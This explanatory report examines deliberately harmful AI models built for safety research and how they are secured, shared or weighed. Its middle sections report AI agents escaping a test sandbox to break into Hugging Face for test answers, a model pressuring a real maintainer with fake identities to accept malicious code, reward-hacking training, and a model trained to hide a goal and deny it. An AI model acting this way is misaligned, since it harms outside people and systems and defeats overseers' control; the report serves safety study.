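With the adapter attached, the model memorised all the profiles, even when the data also included 1,000 harmful examples. The harmful data still had some effect, since the model's score on school maths problems fell from 22.2% to 20.5% after training on 1,000 harmful examples alone. The protection also weakened when the customer trained the model at a much higher learning rate than the one used to make the adapter, but an adapter made at the higher rate worked.

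Later methods use the same idea without an adapter. Preventative steering, introduced by Runjin Chen and colleagues in *Persona Vectors* (2025), adds a pattern of internal activity associated with an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Inoculation prompting does the same with words. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes it as training on examples with an added system prompt that calls for the trait. The harmless result with insecure code requested for educational purposes fits this approach, because the prompt already gave a reason for the code to be insecure.

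A trait that doesn't appear under ordinary prompts may still appear under others. The student model that mentioned wolves, for example, did so under only one system prompt. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which models treated with some remedies for emergent misalignment passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the context resembled their training. Anyone using these methods would need to test the finished model both with and without the harmful prompt.

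Newer defences either combine a harmful component with direct training in refusal or use no harmful component. Tian and colleagues describe Buffer-and-Reinforce, which absorbs harmful updates during fine-tuning and then adds a separately trained module that strengthens refusals. Their own method, SafeHold, uses no harmful component. The company prepares eight safety prompts. At every training step, it trains the model on a complete refusal while keeping the probabilities for the first word of the reply close to the original model's.

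Training the complete refusal matters because a model can start to refuse and still produce harmful content. After harmful fine-tuning, a Qwen coding model had at least a 90% chance of opening with a refusal for 32 test requests, but it went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them. SafeHold lowered the attack success rate by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning, and it beat five other defences by 24 to 71 points. The models refused only 2.7% of the harmless questions in XSTest. For coding models at least, a company can get strong protection without building a harmful component that it would then have to guard or delete.

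## Have such models leaked, escaped or been put to other uses?

A developer that builds and keeps a harmful model takes on several risks. Somebody could steal the weights. If the developer publishes them, people could use them for purposes it never intended. A model that can run commands could act outside its test environment. Somebody who has only read about the method could also build their own version.

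### Theft of the weights

There is no public record of anyone stealing a deliberately harmful model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer might not notice a theft or might keep quiet about it. Thieves have also had little reason to try, since most of the harmful models researchers have described are weak, free to download or easy to rebuild. GPT-Red would be worth stealing for the skill its training added, but OpenAI announced it only in July 2026.

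Ordinary models have leaked. Meta began sharing its language model LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a download link for the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody seems to have broken into Meta's systems, and the most likely source is someone who had received the weights legitimately. A harmful model that a lab shared with outside researchers could leak the same way.

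### Publication and reuse

People have reused harmful models that researchers published. Liu and colleagues released the DExperts models in 2021, including the toxic anti-expert. Surana and colleagues downloaded the small versions for their 2026 replication, so the weights were still available about five years later.

No public report describes anyone using the anti-expert to abuse people. Nobody tracks what happens to a file after a download, so some misuse could have gone unnoticed. But the anti-expert would be an odd choice because it is a GPT-2 model that writes clumsy text by current standards, and far more capable uncensored models are just as easy to get.

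Safety researchers have also reused those uncensored models. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, CARE and AdvGame all used them instead of making a harmful model.

GPT-4chan, by contrast, was not made for a safety purpose. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, took GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for racist abuse. He then had bots post the model's output on the same board about 30,000 times, without telling users that a machine had written it. He also put the weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, where people downloaded them more than 1,000 times before the site blocked access. Kilcher called the project a prank, and hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning it.

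GPT-4chan and the DExperts anti-expert were both made by fine-tuning a public model on abusive posts. Liu and colleagues used the anti-expert to lower the probability of abusive words, while Kilcher used GPT-4chan to send abuse to strangers. But anyone who downloads the anti-expert can have it write abusive comments directly. Blocking access to GPT-4chan did not remove the copies that people already had.

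### The Hugging Face intrusion

There is no public record of a deliberately harmful model acting outside its test environment. The closest cases are two incidents from July 2026, in which frontier models attacked real systems while testers were running them without their usual safeguards. An agent can damage outside systems even if its weights never leave its developer's computers, as long as it has a connection for sending commands.

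The more serious incident began at OpenAI during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the public internet, but they got around that restriction on July 8. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into its systems to look for them.

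When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on July 21, it blamed a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. OpenAI's later technical report attributes most of the intrusion to the unreleased model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The unreleased model was a research prototype of about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things, and never meant to release it. GPT-Red's attacks had taught GPT-5.6 Sol to ignore outsiders' instructions, but that training didn't help here because no outsider was instructing the agents.

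OpenAI had removed or left out several safeguards in order to measure the most the models could do:

- It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests.
- It ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products.
- It left out the system prompts that its products use, which tell a model to stay within bounds.
- It left out auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions before they go ahead.

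The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and gained administrator-level access to a connected group of servers. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's summary of what they took lists no model weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before anyone had identified the attacker, reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The agents also used accounts on four other services and attacked parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

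The agents' actions seem to have been aimed only at getting the answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. Forlini also quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agents issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates it.

OpenAI was slow to recognise what was happening. On June 27, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity by agents in the same test, and staff decided they didn't need to stop it. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed some weaknesses and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, the day before the agents reached the internet again. It didn't connect its models with the Hugging Face intrusion until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker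 response.

Afterwards OpenAI stopped the test, halted all work with the prototype and its derivatives, and locked away the weights. It also tightened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems.

The incident also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face's investigators first asked commercial models to analyse the attack records, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and ran it on their own machines.

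### Did the missing safeguards cause the intrusion?

They were part of the cause. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems it should leave alone. When the model ran with the software and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its level under the short, generic prompts researchers normally use. OpenAI also ran auto-review on records of the intrusion and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Both results are preliminary, and the drop to less than 1% may be the best case.

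The difference in the Codex experiment may have come largely from an instruction to stay within bounds. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reduced refusals, the change that most resembles building a helpful-only model. Models with all their safeguards might never have started on ExploitGym, because OpenAI's product classifiers would have flagged the work as dangerous, and a developer can't measure how well a model hacks if safeguards block it from hacking.

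The tendency to break the rules had a different source, which OpenAI's account suggests was training. In May, agents in ordinary training runs were already looking for forbidden routes to the internet when a task needed a file they couldn't reach. In another training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. OpenAI also found that probing outside the permitted bounds became more common over one of the training runs that produced the prototype.

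The test itself made matters worse. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. A persistent model with an impossible task has a lot of time to look for ways to cheat. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Agents were also more likely to use the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

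The missing safeguards therefore explain why so little stopped the agents better than they explain why the agents tried.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The other incident took place later the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Testers told seven models to retrieve protected data from simulated networks, in 122 runs overall. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, as at OpenAI, but AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so the agents didn't have to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs.

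In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The number of runs with unsanctioned actions differed greatly between models:

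| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The figure for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other figures are derived from AISI's totals. If switching off classifiers were enough to produce this conduct, it should have been more evenly spread across the models.

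Faulty tasks contributed here too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because AISI assumed models with alignment training wouldn't need to be told.

AISI (2026) and Anthropic both published follow-up analyses on October 23. The full version of AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tests how much Mythos 5's mistaken view of its situation mattered. During the incident, the model had described the maintainer as a "persona" created for the exercise, so it might have attacked only because it thought everything was simulated.

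Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

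Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern a form of motivated reasoning, because the model's bad arguments all favoured carrying on. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. An honest mistake about the maintainer would not produce one-sided errors like these. The explicit instruction stopped most of the attacks, which fits OpenAI's finding about the Codex prompt, but 3 in 25 is too high a rate to rely on an instruction alone.

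The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, again with classifiers off. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
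| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

All eight models ran without classifiers, so their absence can't explain why one model attacked 60% of the time and another never did. Training and ability must account for much of the difference. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when an attack looked impractical, and a more capable version might have gone ahead.

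The low rates of the newer Claude models are hard to interpret because the models may have behaved well only because they suspected a test. They raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were just being careful under observation. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to real targets, since it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

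None of these experiments compared the same model with classifiers on and off. The classifiers might well have stopped Mythos 5, whatever its inclinations. Anthropic said the same about earlier incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. In each, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found nothing else as serious, so this conduct appears to be rare. But many of those transcripts were unrelated to hacking, so the search doesn't give a rate for hacking tests.

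### What carries over to harmful models

Neither Mythos 5 nor OpenAI's prototype was built to be harmful. OpenAI's models came closer, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals, but it hadn't trained them to attack outsiders. The incidents still help to show which deliberately harmful models could do something similar.

Many harmful models have no tools, so they cannot act in the world. The DExperts anti-expert only supplies logits, and nobody runs a harm vector. A leak of either might matter, but neither can break into other systems by itself.

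Attacker models are more worrying. GPT-Red keeps revising its attacks until one works, and that kind of persistence caused trouble in July. The agents involved then attacked outsiders because it looked like a way to finish a task, while an attacker model has been rewarded for attacking from the start. In the same situation, it would probably be more skilled and less hesitant.

Whether such a model stays within its limits depends largely on how well its training environment enforces the rules. GPT-Red earned nothing for an attack that broke the rules of its scenario, which should discourage it from breaking them. But this works only if the checks catch every violation. OpenAI's prototype learned some of its bad habits because cheating in faulty training tasks went unnoticed and earned rewards, and a model trained to attack is especially likely to find such faults.

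The five models with clean records in AISI's test show that removing safeguards doesn't by itself make a model dangerous to outsiders. It does remove a layer of protection, which a harmful model lacks by design, so the developer has to rely on containment. Containment failed at OpenAI, and AISI had deliberately left its own incomplete.

### Reusing the method

Someone who wants a harmful model may not need to get one from a safety researcher. When Liu and colleagues published DExperts, they acknowledged that their technique could also generate hateful text. Researchers have since shown that methods of this kind can be reversed to make a model's output more harmful, but there is no well-documented case of anyone using DExperts this way to harass people. Guarding the anti-expert wouldn't prevent such misuse, because a competent programmer could build another from the published description.

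A well-known precedent comes from drug discovery. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes software that a small pharmaceutical company used to design new medicines. The software included a model that predicted toxicity so that it could avoid dangerous molecules. For a conference on the misuse of new technology, the researchers used it to search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

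Like an anti-expert, the toxicity model made the products safer by representing what they should avoid, and the same knowledge could be used to make them more harmful. The researchers hadn't set out to build anything harmful, and they write that they had given little thought to misuse until the conference invited them.

The comparison has limits. The software produced only predictions, some of which were probably wrong, and the researchers made none of the molecules. Turning a design into a weapon would still take materials, equipment and expertise, whereas hateful text can do harm as soon as someone posts it. But the worst outcome from a chemical weapon is much more severe than from a reversed toxicity filter for text, so it can be reasonable to publish the text method and keep the chemical one private, even though both involve the same kind of reversal.

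## How should the weights be secured, and who should have access?

A developer that keeps a harmful model private has to stop people from copying its weights. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only some computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The owner's filters, usage rules and monitoring stay on the owner's servers, so they can't control how the thief uses the copy.

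### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick is *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists 38 ways to steal weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Drawing on interviews with about 30 experts, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
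|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who pick targets at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
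| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, which is a problem for harmful models because staff, contractors and outside testers handle them. The LLaMA leak probably came from someone with legitimate access.

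The experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would hold off every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft published by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues in March 2026, describes how AI companies could reach it by 2028 or 2029. The standard is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The most sensitive weights would sit in enclaves, walled-off parts of a network that has no outside connection. Anyone fine-tuning a protected model, presumably including a researcher making an unsafe copy, would have to work inside an enclave, where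 only approved code runs.

The draft also treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat.

Limiting how fast data can be copied out protects frontier models much better than it protects many of the harmful models used in safety research. At one megabyte per second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days. A rank-16 adapter that modifies 200 large matrices might contain 26 million numbers, or about 52 megabytes, and could be stolen in under a minute. If its base model is public, the thief could then run it. An adapter for a secret base model is of little use alone, so a developer could gain some protection by storing the two separately.

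Harmful variants also create extra copies of the weights. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 attack routes and warns that one such copy can defeat otherwise thorough security. If a researcher leaves a harmful variant on a poorly guarded machine, it exposes most of what the company has spent heavily to protect elsewhere. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, some researchers still had weights on their own laptops, which even SL2 rules out.

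### The same protection as the original, or more?

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives every derivative of a model the same protection level as the original. By that rule, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6 would get ASL-3 protection, the higher of the two levels in the report. Anthropic believes this protection makes the weights hard for most attackers to steal, but not for sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. ASL-3 resembles RAND's SL3, but with weaker protection against insiders.

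Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for some more capable systems, including models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons and models that could automate AI research. For the second group, it also recommends that even the most privileged insiders, up to the chief executive, shouldn't gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. It recommends that developers take account of internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products, a description that fits a helpful-only model well. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

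OpenAI has said less about how it protects its attacker model, GPT-Red. In its announcement, the company says it keeps the model separate from the ones it deploys, but it doesn't specify a security level for the weights.

A helpful-only model can reasonably have the same protection against theft as the ordinary version. Someone who stole the ordinary version could train away its refusals, as Zhao and Dong did with a range of public models, so stealing the helpful-only version would save only a modest amount of work.

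An attacker model should have stronger security than the model it came from, because a thief would also gain its added skill at attacks. Few thieves could afford to repeat GPT-Red's training, so its weights should be protected more strongly than GPT-5.5's. This is an inference, and neither company's documents state such a rule.

Securing the weights doesn't protect the training method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to the techniques behind AI systems, some of which a person can reveal in a brief conversation. OpenAI has already published an outline of how it trained GPT-Red, so keeping the weights secret mainly stops others from getting the results of OpenAI's computing power and large stock of training scenarios.

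### Controlling who can ask questions

Most people who misuse a model don't need to steal it if they can query it. With an ordinary assistant, they have to get past its refusals and the filters around it. A helpful-only model has no trained refusals, so it needs stricter control over queries than its parent model, even if both are equally protected against theft.

Running a model without filters is different from removing its safety training. Anthropic says the models in the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July 2026 ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but still had their safety training, unlike the helpful-only versions it sometimes tests. Products with identical weights can also have different safeguards. rud.is (2026), a personal blog that reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, notes that this was true of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Mythos 5 was available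 only by invitation.

Such controls can fail on a large scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the same risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but often not well enough to stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off logging, which would have made any misuse harder to find.

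As far as the report indicates, these contractors weren't using helpful-only models, so they still faced trained refusals. But there were far more of them than the few dozen people some of RAND's experts would trust with weights. A company could secure its weights well and still give thousands of strangers much of what a thief would want.

Internal use is also hard to monitor. At Anthropic, automated monitors select about 50 records of agents' work each week for researchers to review by hand. According to rud.is, the monitoring doesn't cover all internal use of agents, and there were simple ways to turn it off. A developer that relies on logs to control a harmful model should make sure the people using the model can't turn off the logging.

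### How outside testers get access

The UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI shows why a company would let outsiders use a model without refusals. From May 2025, the institute tried to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it several things that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have:

- helpful-only versions of its models
- prototypes of its safeguards, some of which the testers could have switched off selectively
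- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- accounts that OpenAI's enforcement system wouldn't ban

Helpful-only models are useful for testing the filters around an assistant, because the assistant's refusals can hide the filters' weaknesses. When the assistant refuses, there is no dangerous answer for a filter to catch. A helpful-only model gives the answer, so testers can see whether the filter catches it.

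The two teams met roughly once a week. The institute reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and classifiers in response. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a jailbreak that worked across the whole system, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. This is good evidence that lending out such models can improve safeguards, although the account comes from OpenAI.

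OpenAI doesn't say whether the institute received any weights. Its references to custom configurations and selectively disabled safeguards suggest that the models stayed on OpenAI's systems. That would be safer, because a company can cut off access to models on its servers but can't take back weights it has shared.

Anthropic also uses outside testers. Staff with biosecurity experience from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days questioning helpful-only and standard versions of Claude about known biological weapons. Separately, some customers are exempt from the real-time filters on ordinary Claude models. As of February 2026, they included a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. In November 2025, Anthropic began granting exemptions at large organisations to named individuals instead of to everyone there.

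After the July 2026 incidents, in which models attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of anyone who tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

1. Run the model in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and keep the keys to the model's interface outside it.
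2. Have the model try to escape before the real test, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
3. Check that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other routes.
4. State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
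5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

These rules would suit attacker models equally well. They address the faults that contributed to the July incidents, but they have a short track record. Some tests need internet access. For those, Anthropic and the testers decide together whether they can reliably stop a model that goes beyond its assigned targets.

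### Why OpenAI kept its model and Anthropic published one

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that adversaries can't use the malicious skills it trained into the model. OpenAI can still use GPT-Red's attacks to make its products more resistant.

Researchers at Anthropic made the opposite decision with a different kind of harmful model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model with 70 billion weights and a hidden goal, along with its training data. Anthropic had earlier built a similar model and had four teams investigate it. It later used methods from this exercise to audit its commercial models. The public version is based on Meta's Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could already download.

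The hidden goal is to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores an assistant's answers during training. The researchers first trained Llama on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then rewarded answers that exploited the flaws, and finally trained the model to deny exploiting them. After that last step, it almost never admitted the goal, even to an automated questioner that had been told the goal.

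Sheshadri and colleagues published the model because they think research on auditing would benefit from more public test models. Its fault is realistic, since real assistants also learn to please flawed reward models. Ordinary questioning doesn't reveal its goal, so finding it requires better methods. In a first look inside the network, they found a feature that became active when the model exploited the reward models' flaws.

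Researchers can't test a new way of examining a model's internal activity with only chat access, which is a strong reason to publish the weights. But GPT-Red is useful to defenders mainly for the attacks it writes, and OpenAI can use or share those without releasing the model.

GPT-Red would also give a malicious person a skilled attacker with much of GPT-5.5's ability. The auditing model would be less useful to them, since its bad habits include adding unnecessary decimal places and recommending irrelevant films. Releasing it does make it easier to learn how to train a model to hide a goal, and that knowledge could matter more than the goal itself. This risk seems acceptable for a test model built on public weights.

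Withholding GPT-Red also stops other developers from using it to strengthen their models and outside researchers from using it to check OpenAI's figures. As a compromise, OpenAI could run GPT-Red against other companies' systems and report the weaknesses privately, much as it did with Andon Labs' vending machine.

Publishing the attacks would be risky because anyone still running GPT-5.1 would be exposed to those that imitate a model's own reasoning, even though GPT-5.6 Sol resists most of them.

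### Safeguards for each type of model

Some of the safeguards below are documented practice, while others are inferences from how the harmful models work:

| Safeguard | Most useful for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use the smallest model that works | Anti-experts | Documented: small helper models worked slightly better than large ones in the original DExperts tests |
| Keep the training data narrow | Unsafe copies and harmful adapters | Inference, and a weak one: narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour |
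| Use isolated machines | Attackers and any model that can run commands | Documented: Anthropic's rules for testers |
| Log every query | Helpful-only models | Recommended by RAND for access to weights; extending it to queries is an inference |
| Restrict downloads to approved people | Research models of moderate risk | Inference: LLaMA leaked under such a system |
| Delete the model after use | Harm vectors and models that supply one batch of text | Inference |
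| Share outputs and keep the weights | Attackers | Documented: GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks |

The best way to protect an anti-expert is to keep it small, so that a thief would gain little from stealing it. Developers can't do this with a helpful-only model, because they build it to find out how much their most capable systems can do.

Deletion makes most sense when a model takes little computing power to rebuild. After each experiment, a lab could delete a small toxic model like the one Liu and colleagues built. It would also need to delete or secure the harmful training data, since anyone who has it can repeat the training. Deleting an attacker like GPT-Red would waste an enormous amount of computing power, so isolated storage is more realistic. OpenAI locked away the weights of the prototype involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

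A developer can also study dangerous behaviour without giving the model anything real to attack. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulated tests, where another language model made up the result of every command, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The commands never reached a real machine, so safety did not depend on a secure sandbox. A simulation may miss details of real systems, so it is better suited to studying a model's inclinations than to measuring its hacking ability precisely.

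Restricted downloads seem most useful for models whose risk falls between that of an anti-expert and an attacker, such as a test model with a hidden goal more dangerous than a fondness for films. The developer would know who had received a copy but couldn't stop them from passing it on, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once the weights are public.

### When the harmful part ships with the product

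DExperts and SafeInfer need their harmful model for every reply. A company running either system on its own servers can hide the harmful model from users, but it can't store the model offline, and a busy service needs copies on many machines. SafeMoE has the same problem with its harmful adapters.

If the company publishes the whole system, users control every part of it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that anyone with a model's weights can easily disable safeguards outside the model. They can also modify the model and share copies, which the developer cannot reliably recall. With DExperts, a user could run the toxic model alone or change the sign of α in the formula. In the earlier three-token example, changing α from 2 to −2 raises the probability of the toxic model's favoured token from 6% to 93%.

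Subtracting a harm vector before release avoids shipping a separate harmful part, but it doesn't always hide the vector. If the original model is also public, anyone can subtract the new weights from the old ones:

θ_base − θ_new = λH′

Subtracting the edited model's weights from the original's gives the harm vector, scaled by λ. In the earlier example with three weights, the first weight went from 0.50 to 0.35, a difference of 0.15 in the harmful direction. Adding that difference, or a multiple of it, to the original model would push it towards the harmful copy, even if the vector and the harmful copy had been deleted.

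How much this matters depends on what the harmful part contains. People have already fine-tuned thousands of public language models to disable their safeguards, as Casper and colleagues note, so publishing a part that only makes a model rude or compliant adds little risk. Publishing a part that holds rare knowledge is more dangerous. For example, the experts that REX removes from a model contain much of its knowledge of dangerous biology, so publishing them alongside the reduced model would undo the removal.

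A developer that wants to publish weights should therefore prefer methods that use the harmful model only during training. If a system still needs its harmful part after training, the developer could offer it only as an online service.

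## When does building one do more harm than good?

Security measures can make it less likely that a harmful model gets out, but they can't rule it out. A developer therefore has to decide whether to build the model at all. A simple test uses four quantities:

- B is the harm the model prevents beyond what the best harmless substitute would prevent.
- p is the chance that the model gets out.
- u is its marginal harm if it does, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it.
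- c is the sum of all other costs, including any harm from publishing the method.

Building the model is worthwhile if

B > p × u + c

The highest acceptable chance of escape is therefore (B − c) / u. Escape includes theft, leaks and publication. It should also include an agent attacking outside systems while its weights stay on the developer's computers, as frontier models did in July 2026.

### Two cases with invented numbers

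The numbers below are made up, and only their relative sizes matter:

| | Small toxic anti-expert | Frontier attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented, B | 1 | 10 |
| Marginal harm if it gets out, u | 0.01 | 500 |
| Other costs, c | 0.1 | 0 |
| Break-even chance of escape | None (over 100%) | 2% |

Publishing the anti-expert makes p equal to 1, but the total harm is still only 0.11, compared with a benefit of 1. Publishing it adds almost no harm because anyone who wants abusive text can already download a model that writes it better.

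If an attacker model brings a benefit of 10 units but would cause 500 units of harm if it escaped, building it does more harm than good once the chance of escape exceeds 2%. A 1% chance means an expected harm of 5 and a net gain of 5, while a 5% chance means an expected harm of 25 and a net loss of 15. Staying below 2% may be hard, because RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reliably stop the most capable states from stealing model weights.

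The chance of escape also grows the longer a developer keeps the attacker. At 0.5% a year, it reaches about 2.5% after five years. A developer that deleted the attacker after one year would do more good than harm, but one that kept it for five would need it to keep producing benefits to justify the added risk.

The estimate of u is the weakest part of the calculation. If u were 5,000 instead of 500, the break-even chance would fall to 0.2%. Nobody has measured u for a frontier attacker, so the calculation is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for deciding whether building the model would do more harm than good.

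### Would something harmless do as well?

B includes only the benefit of a harmful model that a harmless substitute can't provide, which can be a small part of the total. In the AdvGame experiments on Qwen2.5, an attacker that had learned only to write prompts in the right format still produced about 87% of the improvement on WildJailbreak that a skilled attacker did, so only the remaining 13% or so counts toward B.

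The substitutes tested for other methods did well in some cases and badly in others:

| Harmful model | Substitute | Result with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic anti-expert | Further training on clean text | Much more toxic output |
| Toxic anti-expert | Searchable stores of toxic and clean text | Nearly as little toxicity, and faster |
| Unsafe copy of an assistant | The assistant criticises its own answer | Equally safe, with better answers |
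| Harmful adapters behind a router | Adapters trained on 8,000 safe answers | Slightly safer, but the data is expensive |
| Removable unsafe branch in an image generator | Training on safe images only | Safer, but with worse pictures |
| Attacker trained by self-play | Untrained attacker | A less robust defender |

Unsafe copies are the hardest to justify building, because Adversarial Contrastive Decoding gets its contrast from a harmful prompt instead, and a prompt adds almost nothing to what an outsider could already do. The case against harm vectors is less clear. SafeHold protects refusals during fine-tuning with only safety prompts, but harm vectors repair a model after fine-tuning, and nobody appears to have tested the two on the same task.

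The case for training GPT-Red is stronger, because a prompted GPT-5.5 kept up with it on easy targets but stalled on hard ones. If OpenAI's models would otherwise have remained vulnerable to the harder attacks, training an attacker could help a lot.

### The argument for building misaligned models

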